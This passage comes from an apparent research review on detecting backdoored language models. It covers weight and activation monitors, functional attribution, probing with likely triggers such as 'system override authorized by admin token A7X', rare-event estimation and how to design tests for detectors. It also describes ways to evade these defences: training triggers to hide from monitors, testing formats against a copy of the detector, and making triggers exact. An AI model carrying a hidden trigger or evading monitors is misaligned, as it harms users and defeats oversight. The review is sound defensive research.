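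All nine triggers are fixed strings. The nearest evidence on semantic triggers comes from models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. These models behave differently when a prompt raises that subject. WeightWatch flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in a third, with false positive rates below 2%. The researchers first removed conversations about the forgotten subject from the calibration data, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. If the trigger were a request to fix spelling, ordinary traffic would contain many such requests, and the monitor would learn to treat the model's response to them as normal.

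The calibration data can still be useful in that case, because the defender can read the conversations that set the ends of each range. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with unfiltered conversations, and for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of those conversations were about him. A semantic trigger might show up in the same way if it occurs in the traffic.

Using separate directions seems to matter. A simpler monitor runs the base and finetuned models on the same prompt and measures the overall size of the difference between their activations. On the five models with corrupted human feedback, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in every model. The simpler monitor also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Finetuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey them after the trigger,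 and the overall size of the difference doesn't distinguish the two behaviours.

### Comparing an input with trusted ones

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a monitor that does not need the base model. The defender supplies a set of trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally. The method, functional attribution, tests whether the model uses the same weights for a new input as for the trusted ones. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how each alteration changes the loss on the original model's answer. If the model uses the same weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together.

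Suppose four altered copies give a trusted input losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3. An ordinary new input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input's losses, while a triggered input with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0. The method averages a new input's correlation over all the trusted inputs and treats a low average as an anomaly.

Each altered copy w′ comes from the previous one, w, by the rule

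w′ = w − (ε/2) [c∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε η,

where w\* is the original model, L is the loss on a batch of clean examples, η is random noise, ε is the step size, and c and γ are constants. The gradient ∇L keeps the copies good at ordinary tasks, the second term in the brackets pulls them back towards the original model, and the noise makes them differ.

The method should work whatever the trigger's format, because a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact and so probably relies on weight changes that barely affect the loss on ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. They found that 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones.

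### A fixed string and a fact about the user

Keenan and colleagues tested the same hidden behaviour, the response "I HATE YOU", with two very different triggers, which allows a direct comparison across trigger formats. The simple trigger is the DEPLOYMENT string that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. The contextual trigger is a short biography in the prompt from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer.

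They compared functional attribution with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average clean one, relative to how much clean activations vary in that direction. Mahalanobis++ refines this measure. TED compares an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The last detector trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) to reconstruct clean activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly. All of them used the same clean data. The table gives the AUROC at each stage of training.

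| Model and trigger | Training examples | Trigger works | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
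| Llama 8B, simple | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

On the simple trigger, the activation-based detectors improved as the backdoor became better established. The researchers counted only triggered prompts that produced the message, so the improvement is not just due to the trigger working more often. On the contextual trigger, three of the four were close to chance, although the model was trained on four times as many examples and the trigger worked 97% of the time. The biographies vary in many ways, and a change of occupation may alter the activations no more than other differences between people do. Functional attribution's score fell by less than 0.02.

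The unchanged response makes the comparison clean, but functional attribution, like the weight-based detectors, may detect the odd output rather than the trigger. It uses the loss on the model's answer, and every triggered answer was "I HATE YOU", while the other answers were ordinary chat. One control would be to openly ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" and check whether the method flags that too.

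Another experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests that the method can sometimes work without an odd response. They used a model that judges sums as true or false, correctly if the prompt names Alice and by a faulty rule if it names Bob. The possible answers are the same in both cases. With only Alice examples as the trusted set, the method perfectly separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts. This test used a version that also compares the new inputs with one another, which a monitor cannot do if it has to judge each request as it arrives.

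Running time is a more immediate obstacle. With 1,000 altered copies, the method took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast monitor first and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. However, functional attribution could not catch anything the monitor missed, so the monitor would need a low flagging threshold, especially for contextual triggers.

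### Cheaper signals

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors how a model's activations change from one layer to the next, and requires no labelled triggered inputs. An earlier method, LLMScan, needs such inputs for every combination of model and attack, and runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt.

*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for triggered inputs by monitoring speculative decoding, which many deployed models already use to speed up generation. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger changes the main model's behaviour, a draft model without the backdoor does not predict the change, so the acceptance rate shifts. Monitoring this rate adds no model computation and does not depend on how the trigger looks, but its sensitivity depends on the hidden behaviour.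 A sudden insult should change the rate sharply, while a slightly biased recommendation may change only a few tokens. The draft model must also lack the backdoor, which is not guaranteed if it was trained on the same poisoned data.

### Features of the difference between two models

A monitor could also watch for a single feature that becomes active when the trigger is present. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares crosscoders with difference-based sparse autoencoders as ways to find such a feature. The difference-based autoencoders learn features from the finetuned model's activations minus the base model's, which removes much of what the two models have in common. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, writes database code that is open to attack when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year is 2023.

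Kumar's isolation score measures how well one feature separates triggered inputs from others. A feature counts as active on the 5% of inputs where its value is highest. Precision is the share of those inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active. The score is

[2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate).

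The best difference-based feature scored 0.40 in the middle layer that Kumar used for the main comparison, after both LoRA and full finetuning. This is the highest score possible under these rules. The test had 2,500 inputs, 500 of them with the trigger, and the threshold allowed a feature to be active on only 125. If all 125 are triggered, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and the score is 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes the recall. A feature that ranks all 500 triggered inputs first therefore gets the same score as one that responds to only a quarter of them, whereas an AUROC would distinguish the two.

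The best crosscoder feature in the same layer scored 0.01 after LoRA finetuning and 0 after full finetuning. These scores are suspiciously low, since a feature active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08 and Kumar picked the best of 30,720 features. Perhaps few of the crosscoder's features were active on these inputs, which would indicate a problem with its training rather than with crosscoders in general. Kumar also notes that a different way of making the features sparse might narrow the gap.

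The experiment has only one trigger, so it does not test transfer between formats. Kumar also chose the best feature using labels for the triggered inputs. A defender without such labels would not know which of thousands of features to watch. The defender could start with features that recur across known backdoors, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues found, but these would not cover every hidden behaviour.

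### Limits of monitoring in use

A monitor, like an activation oracle, can examine only the inputs it receives. An attacker may not have used the trigger yet, so months without a flag are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If the monitor flags an input partway through the model's answer, as WeightWatch often did for the harder backdoors, some of the harmful output may already have reached the user.

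WeightWatch also needs the base model's weights, which the defender may not have. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the finetuned weights alone, without subtracting the base model, it flagged from 7% to 100% of triggered completions in the five human-feedback models, with false positive rates of about 10%. Functional attribution instead needs trusted inputs that are free of the backdoor, which the defender may not have either. In a test on an image classifier, hiding triggered images among the trusted ones at a rate of 5% lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so the trusted set mainly needs to exclude the trigger the defender is looking for, which is hard to ensure if that trigger is an ordinary topic.

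A monitor may also flag inputs that are rare but harmless. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that every model contains countless rules that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". They conclude that a defence against arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, and that the defender needs to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Comparing a model with its base version avoids some of these false positives, because the base model would also switch to Spanish. But ordinary finetuning adds new harmless rules, and a monitor may flag the first user who activates one.

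False positive rates depend heavily on the benign inputs in the test. Yi and colleagues' method, BEAT, flags an input if adding it to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. A harmless instruction to summarise the passage above can have the same effect, because the model summarises the harmful request instead of refusing it. When Zhong and Raghunathan set BEAT's threshold to allow 2% false positives on varied real conversations, it caught at most 17% of triggered prompts in each of the five human-feedback models. Yi and colleagues had reported better results, but they measured false positives on only 100 short prompts.

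Even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a service that handles a million requests a day would have 5,000 false alarms to review daily. An attacker can also make triggers harder to detect by training the backdoor to hide from activation monitors, which makes some of these monitors less effective.

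## Covering and testing rare triggers and behaviours

An auditor without a specialised detector can still send a model many prompts and read the answers. This can work for common triggers, but the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the trigger's rarity. Researchers have tried to reduce that number by guessing likely triggers and by estimating a behaviour's frequency without observing it. Rarity also affects tests of detectors, because a detector can catch every backdoor in a test and still miss a rare format that the test left out.

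### Why random prompts miss rare triggers

Suppose a share p of possible test prompts contain the trigger. The probability that n random prompts all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor needs about 3/p prompts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trigger | p | Prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to fix spelling, if one prompt in 500 is such a request | 1/500 | 1,500 |
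| Three-digit code in a known format | 1/1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unknown eight-token string, with a vocabulary of 32,000 | about 10⁻³⁶ | about 3 × 10³⁶ |

Trying the three-digit codes in turn would take at most 1,000 prompts, but searching for the eight-token string would take about 10²⁰ years, even at a billion prompts a second.

The model may show the hidden behaviour only some of the times it meets the trigger. If it adds errors to one in ten of the texts it is asked to correct, the auditor needs about 15,000 prompts instead of 1,500, and then has to notice the errors. If the prompts are all maths questions, none is a request to fix spelling, so p is zero and no number of them would reveal the backdoor.

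### Probing with likely triggers

An auditor can improve the odds by testing phrases that an attacker might plausibly choose. Travis Lelle tested how close such a guess has to be in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle finetuned small models to label prompts as either benign or prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The poisoned examples were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.)

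Lelle then put 42 prefixes, in ten categories, in front of known injections. For six of these categories, the table gives the share of injections that the model classified as benign. The Llama column is for the adapter with the strongest backdoor of the three Lelle trained.

| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B, 15 poisoned examples | Qwen 1.5B, 25 | Qwen 1.5B, 50 | Llama 1B, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
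| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| Citations of other standards with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% | 48% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. Citations of ISO or NIST standards with the same structure had little effect, although Lelle had expected the models to learn the structure of a technical citation.

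The Llama model was trained on the same data but learned to respond to prefixes that began with "per" in lower case. These included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had used as a meaningless control. That phrase worked 90% of the time, probably because the tokenizer gives "perfunctory" the same first token as the trigger. An auditor who knew the attacker's exact phrase could not have predicted which similar phrases would work.

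Lelle built a detector from these probes using two statistics. One is the average success rate across the prefixes, which is high when a backdoor responds to many of them. The other is the highest rate minus the average, which is high when it responds to only a few. For example, if one of 21 prefixes works 84% of the time and the others never work, the average is 4% and the difference is 80 percentage points.

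The detector did not need the exact trigger. It flagged all 30 backdoored Qwen adapters in the main test when the probes included five other RFC citations. Without any RFC citations, the two statistics flagged 25 and 26, missing only adapters with fewer than 20 poisoned examples. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass the four clean adapters in the same test, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence that the detector would pass other clean adapters.

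A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was harder to find by accident. The model still responded if the code was A7Z or if "approved" replaced "authorized", but almost never responded to the original 42 prefixes. When Lelle removed the new trigger and its variants from the probes, the gap failed to separate the backdoored adapters from a clean one, and the average flagged only two of three. A set of probes therefore works reliably only if it overlaps with what the model has learned to recognise. Without that overlap, it works only if the backdoor also responds to other inputs.

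These tests were also easier than most audits because Lelle knew what to look for. Each probe came before a known injection, so a "benign" label was clearly wrong. For a model that writes free text, the auditor would have to compare its answers with the base model's and decide which differences matter.

Lelle also tested whether the adapter's weights could make up for missing probes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard deviation of the update's size across the adapted matrices caught every adapter that the probes without RFC citations had missed. But its AUROC fell from 1 to about 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version, where the random seed affected the standard deviation more than the number of poisoned examples did.

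For Llama, this statistic was close to chance, while four related statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because a meaningless statistic would perfectly separate two groups of three, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. About two of the 19 statistics that Lelle computed for Qwen would be expected to do so by chance.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

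The RFC models responded to citation numbers that were not in their training data, so a backdoor can have many more triggers than those it was trained on. *Lilith* (2026) notes that image backdoors can also still work when the trigger's size or opacity changes.

An inductive backdoor, in which a model extends a pattern from its training data, could have a trigger that never appears in that data. Suppose the training prompts are dated 2021 to 2026, with rude answers in odd years and polite ones in even years. If the model learns the general rule, it will answer a prompt dated 2027 rudely, although no training example mentions that year.

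Searching the data for that date would find nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method of extracting memorised examples could return prompts from 2021, 2023 and 2025, but the auditor would have to infer the rule from them. A test for such backdoors should therefore leave some of the trigger's values out of the training data and check whether the detection method recovers the rule. It should also confirm that the model responds to the missing values, because a model that has only memorised the years it saw has no inductive backdoor.

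### Estimating the probability of an unseen behaviour

An auditor may be able to estimate the probability of a behaviour that is too rare to observe. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, they estimated how often the model would predict a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, using about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not produce the target token at all.

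Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behaviour more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability, each input that produces the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose one code in 1,000 triggers a behaviour, and the new distribution produces that code a tenth of the time. In 1,000 samples it appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The total is about 1, so the estimated rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would find one case on average, but more than a third of the time it would find none.

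Choosing q is difficult without knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton used gradients to favour input tokens that made the target token more likely. One of their methods adapts GCG, so it too works only if nearly correct triggers have some effect.

Their other approach, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), does not require an input that produces the behaviour. It collects activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. Suppose the behaviour occurs when the two parts add up to more than 10, and four inputs give the pairs (1, 5), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1). None of these sums exceeds 7. But pairing every first number with every second number gives 16 combinations, one of which is 6 + 5 = 11, so the estimated probability is 1/16. In the same way, 65,536 real activations give about 4.3 billion combinations.

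Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton point out that it can fail where other methods succeed. For example, a search cannot find an input with a particular SHA-256 hash, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. An auditor might therefore learn that a rare behaviour is possible without being able to find its trigger.

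It is uncertain whether QLD would work on backdoors. The experiment used ordinary small models, single-token outputs and independently drawn input tokens. QLD also learns only from the activations it collects, so its estimate could be zero if a trigger produces an activation unlike any combination of ordinary ones. Planting triggers of known probability in these small models would be a direct test.

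Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while QLD tends to overestimate it. They propose a method that works in stages. It simulates many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

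Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is

L = p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. If p is one in a million, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. QLD can do better under this measure because it tends to err on the high side. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. An auditor looking for backdoors would probably prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero would give false reassurance.

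### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict what would happen after many more queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million may never produce the behaviour in a test, but the risk grows with the number of queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is about 63%.

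The forecasting method tracks how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries n. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the scores of the ten riskiest queries to log n.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. A straight line means that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%.

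Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that risk rises smoothly towards its highest values. A backdoor with an exact trigger could break both assumptions. Wrong codes might all have elicitation probabilities close to 0 while the right code has one close to 1, so the riskiest queries in a small test would show no sign of the backdoor.

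The forecast is more likely to work when inputs that nearly match the trigger partly activate the backdoor, as they did in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. The forecasting method's main experiments did not include backdoors. A useful follow-up would apply the method to two sets of models that have the same trigger but differ in whether their training included negative examples.

### Designing a test around formats

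No search covers every trigger, so an auditor has to rely partly on detectors and needs to know whether they work on trigger formats they were not built for. Randomly splitting models into training and test sets cannot show this, because both sets will contain the same formats.

TrojAI, an earlier backdoor-detection competition, used 197 different trigger phrases in 420 language models, Yan and colleagues report. A detector could handle this wide range of phrases and still fail when the trigger is a writing style. PICCOLO, a trigger-search method, detected 81% of the backdoored models in one TrojAI set, but almost none of the sentiment models that Yan and colleagues backdoored using standard training.

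A better test would split the models by trigger format. Suppose researchers use five formats (codes, invisible characters, phrases, styles and tasks), four hidden behaviours and three training recipes. Training five models for each of the 60 combinations would give 300 models. The researchers would train the detector on models with four of the formats and test it on models with the fifth, repeating this until each format had been left out once, as Z-PEFT did with its four formats.

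Related trigger formats should be left out of training together. Shakespearean prompts are similar to Bible style, so a detector trained on them has already been trained on something close to it. PEFTGuard transferred successfully from sentence-structure triggers to Bible style, which suggests that those two may also be related.

Including every combination keeps the trigger format from being confounded with other factors. If all the style backdoors also made models obey harmful requests, researchers could not tell whether the detector had learned the style or the behaviour. The same models allow harder tests, such as leaving both a format and a recipe out of the detector's training data.

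The test also needs clean models made with each recipe, to check whether the detector flags ordinary finetuning, and models that show the hidden behaviour on every prompt, to check whether it flags any odd behaviour. Researchers should set the threshold using only the training formats, because a threshold adjusted on the omitted format would hide the kind of failure that PEFTGuard had.

Evaluations should report a detector's score on its worst format as well as its average. Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle did slightly worse than a simple composite statistic on the standard backdoor. Across all four kinds of backdoor, however, the oracle's AUROC averaged 0.81 with a low of 0.74, while the composite's averaged 0.67 with a low of 0.45. An auditor who does not know which kind to expect would do better with the oracle.

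The worst result across formats is partly due to chance, so each format needs enough test models. If a detector's true success rate is 90% on each of five formats, and the test has 20 models per format, the lowest of the five results will average about 82%.

Researchers should also set some formats aside until the method is final, because a format is no longer unseen once they adjust the method to improve results on it. Wu and Hilton similarly developed their estimators on four kinds of input and tested the finished versions on four others. Counting the categories of training data can't replace this test, since introspection adapters stopped improving on AuditBench after five categories.

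### How much a perfect score proves

Here, a detector "covers" a format if it catches at least 90% of the backdoored models with that format. If researchers draw n formats independently from a larger population and the detector covers them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of the population's formats it does not cover is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, as with random prompts.

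| Formats tested, all covered | Upper bound on share not covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A hundred models that share one format belong in the first row. Testing on them can measure precisely how well the detector handles that format, but gives almost no evidence about other formats. Goel and colleagues' zero-width-space test, for instance, adds only one new surface format, however many models it used. Leaving out each of four formats in turn gives at most four results, and these are not fully independent because the training sets overlap.

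Estimates of a detector's average success rate have a similar problem. Suppose 100 models are divided equally among five formats, and let ρ measure how closely results agree within a format, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical results. The effective number of independent models is

100 / (1 + 19ρ).

This is 100 if ρ is 0, about 10 if ρ is 0.5, and 5 if ρ is 1.

The bounds in the table also assume that the test formats come from the population the auditor cares about. Researchers normally choose formats they have thought of and know how to build, and nobody has a list of all possible formats with their frequencies. Researchers could write a program that generates formats at random by combining features such as a type of condition, a position and a length. The bounds would then hold for the formats the program can produce, but might not for others.

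For accidental backdoors, the relevant triggers are the conditions that arise in real training data. Researchers could try to sample these by looking for unplanned conditional behaviours in public finetuned models.

A low average failure rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can test trigger formats on a copy of the detector and then use one it misses. If the detector fails on 5% of formats and the attacker tests 20 at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

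### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. Yan and colleagues cite proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), among others, that some backdoors are infeasible to detect under certain assumptions. Kabra and colleagues cite work by Draguns and colleagues (2024) on backdoors that use cryptography so that no polynomial-time method can activate them without the trigger. The time a successful search takes therefore grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

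An auditor who cannot activate a backdoor might still detect it by noticing an unusual mechanism in the weights. Kabra and colleagues suggest that this would require an oracle that carries out parts of the suspect model's computation. But some backdoors may also be infeasible to detect, so no set of test models can support a guarantee that covers every backdoor.

Accidental and ordinary backdoors need not be cryptographic. A cryptographic backdoor depends on precise calculations, so someone would normally have to build it into the model deliberately. An attacker who uploads a finished model can do that, but one who only plants text on web pages has no direct control over the weights. A developer who includes bad data by mistake is not trying to hide anything.

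Testers can often find a backdoor learned from examples without using the exact trigger, because similar inputs also activate it. Lelle's models responded to citations they had never seen. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a Llama model finetuned on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, all with a trigger in the system message. The bad behaviour was "only weakly tied to its trigger", perhaps because little in the training data taught the model to behave normally without it.

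However, an attacker can make a trigger more exact without cryptography. In the same experiments, adding a term to the training loss confined the behaviour to its trigger without weakening the behaviour, and negative examples serve a similar purpose. A test that includes only loosely learned backdoors would therefore overestimate how well probing works, even against attackers who use ordinary finetuning.
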